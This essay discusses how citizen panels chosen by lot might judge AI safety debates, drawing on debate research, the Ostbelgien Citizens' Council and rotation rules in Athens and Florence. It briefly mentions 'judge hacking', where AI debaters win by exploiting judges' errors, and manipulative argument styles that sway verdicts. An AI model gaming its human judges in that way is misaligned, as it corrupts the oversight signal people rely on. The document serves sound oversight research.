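# Standing, rotating or one-off citizen panels for judging many AI debates

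## The choice: who judges when there are many debates and no answer key

AI debate is a method for training and supervising AI systems. Two systems argue opposite sides of a question in short turns, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI system, decides which side won. Developers can then use this verdict to train or steer the systems. Most research on the method uses questions with known answers, which lets researchers check the judge, but questions of value have no known answer to check against.

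One proposal is to give such questions to citizens drawn by lot, as courts draw juries. Whoever sets up the panel has to decide how long each citizen serves. Citizens could judge for a single session, for several years, or on a panel that replaces a few members at a time. The length of service affects how skilled the judges become, how closely they still resemble the public, and how easily someone can learn to sway them.

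### How a debate produces a verdict

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method. Two AI systems receive a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge then reads the exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." One side's win is the other's loss, so each system gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

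"AI Safety via Debate" uses the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind, and the judge never sees the full list of considerations about beaches, prices and weather. If both debaters are strong, the line of argument they follow is evidence about all the others, because the loser would have taken a better line if there had been one.

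All of this depends on the three researchers' hypothesis that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A counting problem shows why that might be true. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers lie below a billion. The judge cannot count them, but Alice must also split her total between the two halves of the range, and if the total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too. Bob names that half, they split it again, and after about thirty rounds they are arguing over whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues generalise this into a theorem. With perfect play on both sides, a judge of modest computing power can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. They offer it as an analogy, since real debaters do not play perfectly and real judges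 are not algorithms.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports one experiment, which involved no people. Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit and claimed it showed different digits. They revealed six of its pixels to a third program, which had to choose between their claims. Given six random pixels, the judging program named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time.

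People have since judged debates in natural language, with smaller gains. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 online participants on little-known facts about science and technology. Reading a debate between two copies of a strong AI model raised the share of right answers from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser arguing for one answer did not help (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The best result came from pooling several people's votes and giving confident voters more weight, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, although the researchers calculated this by regrouping individual answers afterwards. Letting people discuss the debate before giving a final answer added nothing. These results are decent evidence for using a panel instead of a lone judge, at least on matters of fact.

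### Questions without an answer key

Debates about the prime number, the pixel and the obscure fact about technology all rest on something that someone can check. When a person must break either a promise or the law, a debate can clear up what the person promised and who would suffer. But once the two sides agree on those facts, the remaining dispute is over a value judgment, and the judge has nothing to check it against.

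The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, keeps this difficulty out of its main research problem on human judges. Its *Cognitive Science* agenda assumes that every AI output has a quality someone could in principle know. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, dropped this assumption and staged debates on 145 moral and contested questions. They could not compute the judge's accuracy, so they measured which side won more often. Models were more persuasive when they defended positions they had already taken consistently on their own, but this is weaker than showing that lying is hard. The judge was another AI model, so the result is little evidence of how citizens would vote.

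Some answers are better than others even without an answer key, but it still matters who the judges are. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) treats the right answer as the one people would give if they had all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time to think, and help in noticing their own biases. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. Nobody can observe it directly, and Irving and Askell expect that people and cultures would still disagree even there. They also note that some answers are correct only locally. For example, how much of an investor's money a trustee ought to hand back can depend on the norms of their community.

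The holiday example hides this problem because the traveller is the judge, and only the traveller's taste counts. No single person has the standing to decide a question that affects millions of others, and greater accuracy would not provide it. If only accuracy mattered, the case for human judges would already look shaky. In Rahman, Issaka and colleagues' *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges with assigned human personas reached 78.5% accuracy on disputed factual claims about COVID-19 after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

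The argument for citizens is therefore mostly about authority. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) makes it with an analogy to elections. Even if an AI could predict the winner with certainty, the prediction would not replace the vote, because the outcome gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. The essay *Human AI complementarity* argues from accuracy instead, claiming that values are the one kind of data on which people are by definition more accurate than any AI. That may hold for humanity as a whole, but twelve particular people are only a sample and can misjudge what the rest would conclude.

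One way to pick a panel is sortition, which means choosing people for a public task by lot, usually with quotas so that the group resembles the population. Its best-known modern form is the citizens' assembly, in which a representative sample of the public works through a contentious issue and makes recommendations. People often regard these recommendations as more legitimate than what ordinary legislatures produce (*Habermolt*, 2026). Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, suggest using the selection methods of citizens' assemblies to choose the people who give feedback to AI systems.

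Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, applied sortition, or selection by lottery, to an existing set of ratings of AI answers from a skewed group of volunteers. The researchers set quotas to match US adults on seven attributes, including age, education and religion. An algorithm then built a lottery over all the panels that met the quotas, making the lowest chance of selection for any rater as high as possible. Raters alike on all seven attributes had equal chances. The quotas apply to one attribute at a time, so a panel can have the right shares of young people and graduates but too few young graduates.

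### Why one verdict is not enough

A citizens' assembly typically meets on one issue, reports and disbands, but training an AI system requires many verdicts. For a system that acts step by step, such as a robot, Irving and colleagues call for one debate per action during training. Because this would take too much human time, they propose training a second model, a reward predictor, to imitate the human judges and decide most of the debates. People would still have to judge the debates from which the predictor learns, and further ones to check that it still agrees with them. The panel's standard would also matter more, because the predictor would apply any quirk in it to thousands of debates that no citizen reads.

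The shortage has grown as AI systems produce more for people to check. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026), a paper from AISI, lists five bottlenecks in human supervision. Citizen panels face two of them: limited attention and throughput, and plural and contested values. People usually deal with scarce attention by working faster or hiring a few people full time, but they usually deal with contested values by including many people and giving them time to think. AISI's agenda leaves open whether extra time for reflection helps or hurts once it reduces the number of judgments raters can supply.

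A developer also couldn't gather a large stock of verdicts once and close the panel. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, describes human values as varying across people and cultures and changing over time. Verdicts from five years ago may no longer match what the public thinks, and neither may the views of panel members who have served for five years and talked mostly to one another.

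### Five settings and four kinds of panel

Anyone designing a body for this work has five main settings to fix.

Length of term is how long a citizen serves. The share of seats replaced at each change can range from none to all. A re-service ban stops former members from serving again, for some years or for life. Pool size is the number of citizens on call at any one time, which can be far larger than the number who judge a given debate. The last setting, assignment, is whether every member judges every debate or a lottery assigns members to particular debates.

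Four designs come up again and again, and they differ mainly in how they combine these settings.

| Design | Length of term | Seats replaced at each change | Re-service ban | Size of pool | Assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off panel | One session or one batch of debates | All | Easy to apply in a large population | The panel itself | Everyone judges the whole batch |
| Standing panel with fixed members | Long, perhaps years | None until the term ends | Matters only when the term ends | The panel itself | Everyone judges every debate |
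| Rotating panel | Fixed, often a year or two | A part, such as a quarter | Needed, or leavers can return at the next draw | The panel itself | All sitting members judge every debate |
| Pool with case lottery | Fixed period | All or part of the pool | Applies to the whole pool | Many times the number who judge one debate | A fresh lot for each debate |

A rotating panel is a kind of standing panel, since the body continues while its members change. The permanent citizens' council in Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, works this way. The designs can also be mixed. For example, a large pool could replace a quarter of its members every few months and draw judges by lot for each debate.

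In a rotating panel with evenly spaced changes, the share of seats replaced at each change equals the time between changes divided by the length of a term. If members serve twelve months and the panel changes every three months, a quarter of the seats turn over each time. Longer terms therefore require either less frequent changes or smaller ones.

Pool size determines how much experience each judge builds up. The average number of verdicts per member is the number of debates times the judges per debate, divided by the pool size. With 1,000 debates and twelve judges per debate, each member of a fixed panel of twelve judges all 1,000. In a pool of 300, the average member judges 40, and two successive panels share no members about 60% of the time.

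Bans on serving again can make quotas harder to fill. In the study by Sana and colleagues, the quotas limited the panel to 145 people because few people from some groups had volunteered. A long ban would use up the volunteers from those groups first, so a small region with a strict ban may be unable to fill a balanced panel after a few rounds.

### What long service might bring

The hope is that judges will improve with practice, a possibility Irving and colleagues raised in 2018. Someone who has read a hundred debates may well spot an evasive answer sooner than someone reading their first.

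The first worry is professionalization, where lay judges come to think and act as a trained group. They may judge more consistently, but they become a poor sample of the public whose values they were supposed to bring.

Capture means that a panel comes to serve the people who argue before it, run it or lobby it. Long terms give outsiders time to get to know the members. They also keep the same judges in place, which makes it easier for AI debaters to win by exploiting the judges' errors (judge hacking).

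Drift is a gradual change in the panel's standard that the debates do not cause. It is hard to see without an answer key, because the verdicts would be much the same whether the panel had grown harsher or the public had changed its mind.

The size of these effects is still guesswork because, as far as published work shows, no citizen body has ever judged a long run of AI debates. The closest example is the panel of 145, which researchers selected from people who had already rated AI answers for another project. Its members never met or saw a debate, and no later panel replaced them. Rahman and colleagues did have people judge debates, but as subjects in an experiment on factual claims. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each judged one debate about a detective story. Manipulative styles of argument pulled verdicts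 towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues also gave each participant a single debate, to keep one debate from influencing the judgment of the next. This is sound experimental practice, but it removes the effect that matters most for a panel that sits for a year. Evidence on long service must instead come from citizens' councils and older lotteries that rotated their members, from courts, and from experiments in which people judge similar cases repeatedly.

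## Permanent citizens' bodies chosen by lot today

Ostbelgien, a Belgian region of about 77,000 people, has its own parliament, which makes law on subjects such as education and health. Since 2019 the region has also had a permanent Citizens' Council, whose members are chosen by lot and replaced in stages. Political scientists have studied this rotating panel from the start.

However, the Council chooses questions rather than judging them. It hands each one to a new group of citizens, who meet for a few days, make recommendations and disband. The model therefore combines a rotating panel with a series of one-off panels, and only the one-off panels do something like judging a debate.

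### How the Ostbelgien model works

The regional parliament passed the founding decree unanimously on 25 February 2019. Niessen and Reuchamps (2020) describe its rules in *Institutionalising Citizen Deliberation in Parliament*. Both were among the 14 experts who designed the model, and they and their colleagues wrote most of the later evaluations. They know the system well but did not evaluate it as outsiders.

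The Council has 24 seats. Under the 2019 rules members served 18 months, and every six months eight of them left and a lottery filled their places. Only people who had already sat in a Citizens' Assembly (the temporary panel) could enter the draw, and service was voluntary. Members aim for consensus, and if they can't reach it, a decision needs the support of two thirds of those present. The chair serves for at most six months, and the post alternates between men and women.

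Most of the Council's power lies in setting up assemblies in which other citizens deliberate. It decides how many to hold and, for each one, chooses the topic, writes the exact question, sets the size, programme and budget, and appoints the moderator. Afterwards it checks what politicians have done with the recommendations. A permanent secretary, a parliamentary official, handles administration for both the Council and the assemblies under the Council's supervision.

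Each assembly has 25 to 50 members. Organisers of such panels usually write to a large random sample of residents, then draw members from those who accept, balancing the group by age, gender, place of residence and social background. In Ostbelgien anyone aged 16 or over can take part, including foreign residents, but most holders of public office cannot. The assembly hears experts and people with experience of the issue, then drafts recommendations. These need a four-fifths majority if the assembly can't reach consensus, and members who disagree can have their view attached to the final text.

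Members of the assembly then present their recommendations to a parliamentary committee in public. The committee and the minister don't have to accept the recommendations, but at a second meeting they must respond to each one and give reasons for any refusal. A third meeting, a year later, covers progress.

The choice and wording of a question can affect the result considerably. The first Council received 23 suggestions from the public, according to *Le Parlement de la Communauté germanophone comme laboratoire de participation citoyenne* (Gebauer, Sautter and Reuchamps, 2024). It dropped ten as too narrow or outside the region's powers, and asked the public to sign in support of the rest. Only two, on the situation of care workers and on inclusive schooling, reached the required 100 signatures. The Council then widened the care topic to cover patients as well as staff, so the first assembly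 spent part of its time on a question the original suggestion had not raised.

For AI debates, Ostbelgien is therefore good evidence about how to run a rotating body but poor evidence about the effects of long service on judges. The Council's members have typically deliberated on one policy topic before they join, and none has heard a hundred similar cases. Memory obviously helps with the tasks that continue from year to year, such as pressing a minister for an answer.

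### Who reaches the Council

The lottery for the Council draws from people who have already opted in several times. In June 2019 the secretariat invited 1,000 residents to join the first Council, and 115 said yes. Niessen and Reuchamps call this a good response, since only about 5% usually accept. Under the normal rules, a future Council member has to accept an invitation to an assembly, attend it, and then volunteer again.

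People who do all of that are unlikely to be typical. In *Agenda-setting and Monitoring Citizens' Assemblies*, an observation study, Gebauer, Sautter and colleagues noticed that some members researched the topic on their own, became very invested in it and drove the drafting. This investment also led people to continue into the Council. So a standing body may differ from the public even before service changes its members. An AI developer who recruited judges for two years instead of a weekend should expect the same problem, even with careful quotas.

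Some participants later enter politics. BRF, the region's German-language broadcaster, reported that Mechtilde Neuens, a Socialist member of the regional parliament, drew on her own time in the citizens' dialogue when parliament debated a later assembly's proposals. One case is little evidence of how common this is, or of whether the dialogue led her into politics. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2022) notes more generally that people who serve on such panels often become active in civil society and sometimes in party politics.

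Finding enough members was also difficult. Replacing eight members every six months takes sixteen new people a year, so a single assembly of 25 would have to send almost two thirds of its members to the Council. The first Council could not recruit from assemblies because none had met yet. Each of the six parties in parliament named one member, six more came from a trial panel on childcare in 2017, and the remaining twelve came from the 115 volunteers.

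Dropout shrank the pool further. Niessen, Gebauer and colleagues (2022), in *Observation report on the second citizens' assembly of the permanent citizens' dialogue*, counted 24 people at the first session, 22 at the second, 13 at the third and 14 at the last. Of those 14, one was under 25 and four were between 25 and 55, leaving nine older members. The rules did not allow replacements for people who left after deliberations had begun.

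Most absentees cited Covid, so these figures are a poor guide to dropout in normal years. They do show how quickly a panel can lose its balance when it has no substitutes. Niessen and colleagues suggested recruiting more people at the start and postponing any session with fewer than about 15 members, and the organisers enlarged later assemblies.

### What politicians did with the recommendations

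Gebauer, Sautter and Reuchamps traced all 45 recommendations from the first two assemblies to parliament's final reports in 2022. Two people coded each response separately and settled disagreements with the rest of the team.

| Politicians' response | Care | Inclusive schooling | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Accepted with minor changes | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Accepted with major changes | 4 | 7 | 11 |
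| Already in place | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Refused | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Total | 14 | 31 | 45 |

The acceptance rate depends heavily on what counts as acceptance. Politicians adopted 18% of the recommendations unchanged and 58% in some form, but they changed the aim of eleven recommendations or used them as little more than inspiration. The care assembly, for example, wanted several kinds of nursing training that students could move between, because it thought the region was losing trainees to Germany. The government feared this would lower standards and instead offered easier entry to people who already had a qualification in care.

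The schooling assembly did worse, with nine refusals against one. Gebauer and colleagues attribute much of this to the pandemic, which interrupted the meetings and shrank the working groups. Those who stayed did not want to delete absent members' unfinished ideas, so weak proposals reached parliament.

A lack of background knowledge also hurt both assemblies. Nobody had briefed the members on what the region could legislate about or which policies already existed, and nine of the 45 recommendations asked for something already in place. The second group repeated the first group's mistake because the first had passed nothing on to it. This is a drawback of one-off panels, though it may be easy to fix. The Council later had an information booklet prepared for new assemblies.

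According to a later count in *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact*, an article marking the model's fifth anniversary, parliament adopted 41 of the first four assemblies' recommendations, whole or in modified form. Seven came from the care assembly and 20 from the assembly on affordable housing. The housing assembly had produced 45 ideas (Mehr Demokratie's *45 ideas on the future of housing* describes its work), so parliament adopted a little under half of them in some form.

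These two counts appear inconsistent. Excluding care and housing, only 14 of the 41 recommendations cover schooling and digitalisation, yet Gebauer and colleagues had found 17 schooling recommendations with at least partial support in 2022. Either the two counts use different definitions or some of that support never became policy.

Neither count measures how well the citizens judged. Several recommendations that politicians accepted in full matched reforms already under way, so a panel could score highly by proposing what the government already planned. Gebauer and colleagues could not tell whether politicians were simply picking the ideas they liked. A developer who rated citizen judges by how often its own staff agreed with their verdicts would have the same problem.

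### Workload and the role of the secretariat

Sources differ on how often the Council meets. The decree requires it to hold a meeting each year to settle the number and subjects of the assemblies, and lets it set its other meetings itself. In 2022 Bertelsmann Stiftung described monthly meetings, while the fifth-birthday article mentions only an annual one to choose topics. Both can be right, because the Council also spends time on follow-up, but the monthly figure dates from a busier period and may no longer hold. The Council still chooses topics yearly. BRF's *Bürgerrat Ostbelgien sucht neue Themen für Bürgerversammlung 2027* reports that in November 2026 the Council asked residents for ideas for the autumn 2027 assembly and planned to choose one in the new year.

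Follow-up turned out to be the Council's most demanding task. The decree required public meetings with politicians but did not specify what the Council should do between them, so members had to work this out themselves. Covid then delayed follow-up on the care assembly until it overlapped with follow-up on the schooling assembly. Members felt overwhelmed, according to the observation study by Gebauer and colleagues, and decided to hold only one assembly a year.

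Citizens who wanted apprenticeship-style training left the Council after meeting an elected official whom they found "ill-prepared and unwilling to openly engage". At a later public meeting, they were accused of giving up. Politicians then began inviting the Council to committee meetings more often. The next follow-up produced no major discontent, even though parliament had refused far more of the recommendations. People seem to have minded refusal less when someone had talked to them about it.

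The original 18-month terms were also too short for members to follow a topic to the end. Bertelsmann Stiftung put the time from the choice of a topic to the final parliamentary meeting at close to two years. For the assembly on pupils' emotional skills, the Council picked the topic in March 2024, the recommendations reached parliament that November, and parliament adopted the final report on 30 March 2026 (Parliament of the German-speaking Community's *Ausschuss III*). Even a member who joined the Council on the day it chose that topic would have left before parliament adopted the report.

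The permanent secretary stays throughout, and the observers found that citizens relied on her heavily. She suggested how the Council could track recommendations and explained how parliament worked. She also drew up the assemblies' shortlists of experts, almost all from the region, and members asked for no others. The moderator had a similar influence. When the first two assemblies resumed after their Covid breaks, he summarised their progress and based the agenda on his summary, which mostly used the experts' points and left out the citizens' own.

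This finding casts doubt on whether rotation keeps a panel independent, because the members change every few months but the staff who brief them don't. A debate panel would likewise rely on staff for instructions, the choice of debates and answers to procedural questions.

The evidence comes from handwritten notes on two assemblies held during a pandemic, so it may overstate the problem. Things appear to have improved since. In *The Ostbelgien Model*, Velghe, Bottin and colleagues (2025) describe a Council that now arranges informal meetings with ministers and sends representatives to committee sessions. They also report that good deliberation is slowly becoming a habit there, but give no measurements.

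### How the rules changed after five years

Parliament amended the decree about five years after passing it. It cut the number of assemblies from between one and three a year to five per parliamentary term, or roughly one a year. Velghe and colleagues attribute this to the workload of staff and Council members, who could not follow up several sets of recommendations at once. Parliament also dropped the 100-signature threshold, which few public suggestions had reached.

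The Council also now replaces a third of its members after each assembly instead of every six months. Stephan Pesch reported for BRF that the amendment brought the length of a Council term into line with the assemblies. Neither account gives the new term in months, but if assemblies take place once a year, a full term would be about three years, twice the original length.

In theory, this solves two problems. Each assembly has to supply only eight new Council members, and a member can follow a topic from selection to final report. But members spend longer with the same ministers and officials, and the whole body takes about three years to turn over instead of 18 months. The move towards slower rotation is significant because this is the one rotating body with several years of records. However, the Council slowed rotation to help with follow-up, a task that judges of AI debates would mostly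 not have.

The last change gave politicians a say over topics. At least one must now come from the Bureau, where all the political groups set parliament's agenda. According to Pesch, the Council may choose from three proposals. Before the change, in 2022, Bertelsmann Stiftung had named citizens' complete control of the agenda as one of the model's three unique features. Velghe and colleagues think the change could help if it gives citizens more input before politicians make policy, but they warn that parliament's control over the agenda will need attention.

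### Two assemblies, two answers on school phones

In 2022 a citizens' assembly in Ostbelgien proposed a partial ban on smartphones in schools. A later group argued for a total ban, and a ban took effect in 2025. Carnegie UK (2026), a foundation that works on wellbeing and democracy, lists this among the model's achievements.

From the start of the 2025–26 school year, pupils in primary and secondary schools may not use smartphones, smartwatches or other connected devices, even during breaks, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgium to enforce nationwide school ban on mobile phones this term*. Noah Heinen and Pierre Schell report for BRF that pupils may still bring a phone to school, that the ban covers only private use, and that schools settle the details themselves.

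It is unclear how much the citizens contributed to the ban. Heinen and Schell credit an agreement between the school networks and the government and don't mention the assemblies. The party Vivant had proposed a legal ban (BRF), while the Socialists opposed a general ban and wanted schools to keep their autonomy (BRF). One secondary school in Eupen had already had a ban for about three years, and Belgium's French-speaking community acted shortly before Ostbelgien did. The assemblies may have influenced politicians or just been part of a wider trend.

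Carnegie UK does not explain why two groups from the same small population gave different answers, but there are at least three possible reasons.

The groups were probably considering different questions. Carnegie UK doesn't name the assemblies, but the timing suggests that the one on digitalisation recommended the partial ban and the one on pupils' emotional skills, which reported in November 2024, recommended the total ban. People discussing access to technology might well be more lenient about phones than people discussing children's emotional lives.

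Public opinion may also have shifted between 2022 and 2024. Schools were trying out bans and other governments were introducing them, so a later group could have reflected a real change of mind.

The difference could also be luck. Suppose 75% of the public favoured a total ban, and randomly drawn assemblies of 30 people voted on it without discussion, with a four-fifths majority needed to pass it. About 35% of assemblies would adopt the ban, and two assemblies would reach opposite results about 45% of the time. Real assemblies talk until most members agree, and their members are not a pure random sample, so these figures only illustrate how easily small groups can differ.

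One-off panels judging AI debates would disagree with one another for all of these reasons. The phone case can't separate these causes, because it wasn't designed as a test and involved only two groups, with no control over what they heard. To separate them, organisers would need to show several groups the same debate and background material, both at the same time and again later.

### Permanent bodies with other divisions of labour

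Reuchamps, in *Institutionalizing citizens' assemblies in Belgium*, counts four Belgian parliaments with permanent citizens' assemblies in different formats, and observes that around the world some such bodies disappear quickly while others grow.

The Brussels regional parliament set up mixed committees about a year after the Ostbelgien model began. Each has 45 citizens and 15 members of parliament, who learn about a topic, deliberate and write recommendations together. Brussels has no standing citizens' council, so parliament sets the agenda and follows up on the recommendations.

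Politicians who helped to write a recommendation have a reason to carry it out, and Bertelsmann Stiftung counts this as a strength of the Brussels design. The equivalent on a panel judging AI debates would be to give a quarter of the seats to the developer's staff, which would undercut the reason for using citizens.

Niessen and colleagues proposed a gentler way to mix citizens and politicians in Ostbelgien. Citizens would meet for two or three weekends to hear experts and settle their first priorities before members of parliament joined them. In a debate panel, staff could likewise wait to explain a technical constraint until the judges had recorded a first verdict, so that any change in the votes would be visible.

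Paris, by contrast, gave its citizens more to do. In October 2021 the city council voted for a process similar to Ostbelgien's, in which citizens can also evaluate past policies and choose the yearly theme of the participatory budget, which residents help to allocate. Evaluating an existing policy is closer to judging a debate than choosing topics is, because citizens have to say whether someone else's work is good. That makes Paris the more interesting place to look for effects of continued service. A study there would need to compare how new and experienced members judge the same policy, because acceptance rates like those from Ostbelgien would not be enough.

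Luxembourg has not yet set up a permanent body. A study by its Chamber of Deputies (2026) examines whether one is feasible, drawing on evaluations of two national panels from 2021 and 2022, one on the country's future to 2050 and one on climate.

A permanent citizens' body can be short-lived without a law behind it. Velghe and colleagues credit the Ostbelgien decree with securing the dialogue beyond the next elections, and doubt that the bodies in Brussels and Wallonia are equally safe. A company could even more easily close a citizen panel it had set up voluntarily, and its managers would be most tempted to do so after a run of verdicts they disliked.

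### From citizens' assemblies to panels on AI

DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, argues that selection by lot and deliberation should guide how societies govern AI. It considers questions about AI's effects political as well as technical, so company owners, experts and politicians should not settle them alone. Because not everyone can take part in every decision, a lottery lets the responsibility pass from one group of people to another. It has no active project on the subject, and its proposal does not specify how long members would serve or how often they would be replaced.

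DemocracyNext also suggests that deliberation could usefully slow decisions down a little. That is a reasonable aim for a law on AI, but it suits AI training much less well because developers need a steady supply of verdicts.

Ostbelgien has started eight citizens' assemblies in seven years. The eighth, which began in September 2026, has about 30 members and five meetings to discuss land use and how to draw people back to village centres (BRF's *Achte Bürgerversammlung startet*). If each meeting takes a day, the assembly will take about 150 days of citizens' time. Judging 1,000 debates with twelve citizens each, at an hour per debate, would take 1,500 eight-hour days, as much as ten such assemblies.

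The comparison makes the task look harder than it is, though. Ostbelgien had to cut back to one assembly a year mainly because of the follow-up, which included committee hearings, progress reports and meetings with ministers. A verdict on an AI debate needs much less follow-up, and the panel could leave that work to someone else. Citizens' time would still be a large expense.

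## Rotation rules in historical lotteries

The Ostbelgien Council has only seven years of records. Athens and Florence ran political lotteries for much longer, Athens in the fifth and fourth centuries BCE and Florence from 1328 to 1495. In both cities powerful people badly wanted to stay in office, so the rules had to withstand more pressure than a citizens' assembly's rules usually face. Neither city tried to mirror its population. Athens admitted only male citizens, and Florence admitted only guild members who had passed vetting.

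In *Politics*, Aristotle listed the choices to be made about any public office: how long it lasts, whether the same person may hold it again, who is eligible and who chooses the holder. Both cities had rules on all of these, and Athens also used lotteries to divide tasks among the members of a body.

| Kind of rule | Athens | Florence |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on a person's term | One year on the Council, one day in a court | Two months in the top executive, three or four in its two advisory councils |
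| Limit on return | Two terms on the Council in a lifetime, one in most other civilian offices | A waiting period after holding office, and a bar while a close relative held one |
| Sharing of tasks within the body | A new chairman every day, by lot | The top post moved round the city's four quarters |
| Control of the list | Local districts and tribes | Commissions that vetted candidates, and officials who preselected names |

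### Short terms

The Athenian Council prepared business for the Assembly, the mass meeting of citizens, and oversaw public officials. *Sortition, Rotation and Mandate* (Owen and Smith, 2018) describes a yearly lottery for the Council's 500 seats, fifty for each of ten tribes. The tribes were administrative units that reformers had created to break the power of aristocratic families. Members had to be at least thirty and served for one year.

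Athenian jurors served for one day at a time. Every year the city drew a pool of 6,000 citizens, and a further lottery assigned jurors from the pool to particular courts. A lesser case had 501 jurors and the most serious up to 1,501. They listened to both sides and voted without discussing the case. Of the two cities' systems, this one came closest to a panel that judges AI debates, and in modern terms it was a pool with case lottery. If the whole pool had turned up every day, two courts of 501 on different days would have shared only about 42 jurors, so anyone who had bribed one court would have had to bribe a mostly new set of jurors in the next.

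The Athenian Council, whose members served for a year, used to judge plans for public buildings and award the contract for the robe of the goddess Athena. According to Aristotle, in *The Athenian Constitution*, a jury drawn by lot took over this work because people thought the Council had shown favouritism. This is the best evidence from Athens that a year is long enough for interested parties to improperly influence a panel. But the juries were also larger, and Aristotle thought that small bodies were easier to corrupt than large ones, so the shorter service may not have been the main reason for the change. A panel of twelve citizens would lack the protection of size even if it sat for one day.

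Short service also widened the range of people willing to serve. *Politics Book 6* (1944 translation) recommends that cities short of revenue have large courts that sit on only a few days, because well-off people will leave their private business briefly but not for long. Organisers of modern panels have a similar problem recruiting people with demanding jobs or small children.

Florence had even shorter terms for its highest offices. Its executive, the Signoria, consisted of eight priors and the *gonfaloniere di giustizia*, or standard-bearer of justice, who all served for two months. According to Brown University Library's *Brief Historical Overview*, two councils advised them, one with twelve members who served for three months and the other with sixteen who served for four. Together these 37 posts had 150 openings a year. According to *Wealth Accumulation and Institutional Capture* (Belloc,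 Drago and colleagues, 2022), the aim was to let many people take part and stop any one family from prevailing for long.

Frequent draws also helped Florence meet quotas that a small council could not meet all at once. On the council of twelve, three seats belonged to the minor guilds of artisans and shopkeepers, but the city had four quarters, so each election left one quarter without a minor guildsman. The gap rotated among the quarters in a fixed order, so each missed out once a year. A panel of twelve that cannot include every region or age group could rotate the gaps in the same way. This would work much better with a new panel every few months than with one that sits for three years.

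Short terms did not stop a few people from dominating a body while they sat on it. In *Against Androtion* (1935 translation), Demosthenes complains that a few speakers and a financial clerk had kept the Council chamber as "their private preserve". He argued that a conviction would make ordinary members rely on their own judgment instead of leaving business to the orators. The account is partisan, since Demosthenes wrote the speech for Diodorus, who was prosecuting one of those speakers, but both men expected an Athenian jury to believe it. The courts avoided this problem because their jurors did not deliberate. Citizens judging AI debates could also vote without discussion. Their judgments might be little worse for it, since discussion did not improve judges' answers in experiments by Carro and colleagues. Those experiments concerned facts, though, and people may need to talk more when they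 disagree about values.

### Limits on return

A short term achieves little if the same person can return immediately. In Athens, a citizen could serve on the Council twice in his life and hold any other civilian office once, but he could hold military offices any number of times.

These limits forced Athens to use a large part of its citizen body. Even if everyone had served on the Council twice, it would have needed 250 newcomers a year. Athens also had some 700 other magistrates, a figure that *Seven Hundred Archai in Classical Athens* (Hansen, 1980) examines. Owen and Smith cite an estimate that about a third of all citizens served on the Council at some point. Athens may have allowed a second Council term simply because it would otherwise have run short of eligible citizens. A small region that wanted a lifetime ban on repeat service for its debate panel would have to check that it had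 enough eligible people.

Florence used temporary bans, called *divieti*. Officials drew names from bags and then checked whether each man could serve at that moment. They passed over anyone who had held office too recently, had a close relative in office, or was absent, under age or behind with his taxes. They kept drawing until every seat was filled. The records distinguish men who were "seen", meaning their names were drawn, from men who were "seated".

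The ban on relatives mattered because political power in Florence belonged to families. With only a limit on individuals, a brother or cousin could have taken over a seat when a man's term ended. *Les acteurs politiques de la Florence communale (1350-1430)* (Klapisch-Zuber, 2004) describes many rules that kept members of one lineage from holding certain offices together. The modern equivalent would cover people with a shared interest in the verdicts, such as members of the same campaign group or employees of the same AI company.

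Bans on relatives holding office together can cause trouble when few people are eligible. Book 5 of the *Politics* reports that several Greek oligarchies had such bans on fathers and sons, or brothers. At Massalia, now Marseille, the excluded men caused disturbances until the rulers admitted them. At Cnidos, a quarrel among the ruling families gave the people a chance to overthrow them.

Popular office-holders also put pressure on the limits. The Greek city of Thurii, in southern Italy, let its generals stand for re-election only after an interval of five years. Some young commanders with a following among the soldiers wanted to abolish the rule. The magistrates resisted at first, then gave way, thinking that the changes would stop there. More followed, and a small group of families ended up in control. Aristotle used the story to illustrate his theory of how constitutions decay, and it probably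 leaves out other causes. A debate panel could easily face similar pressure, because staff would be reluctant to lose their quickest and most reliable judge.

Exemptions from a ban on repeat terms deserve as much attention as the ban itself. The oligarchs who took over Athens in 411 BCE drafted a constitution that barred anyone from holding an office more than once, but it exempted the posts of general and Council member, from which they meant to govern.

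### Lotteries for tasks within the body

In any group that sits for a year, the people who set the agenda and run the meetings have more influence than the rest. In Athens, the fifty Council members from each tribe took charge of business for a tenth of the year, calling the meetings and drawing up the agenda. A lottery decided the order in which the tribes served.

Every day a lottery chose a president from the fifty Council members whose tribe was in charge. For a night and a day he held the public seal and the keys to the sanctuaries containing the treasury and the records, and he could never be president again. Each tribe was in charge for 35 or 36 days, so about seven in ten Council members had a turn.

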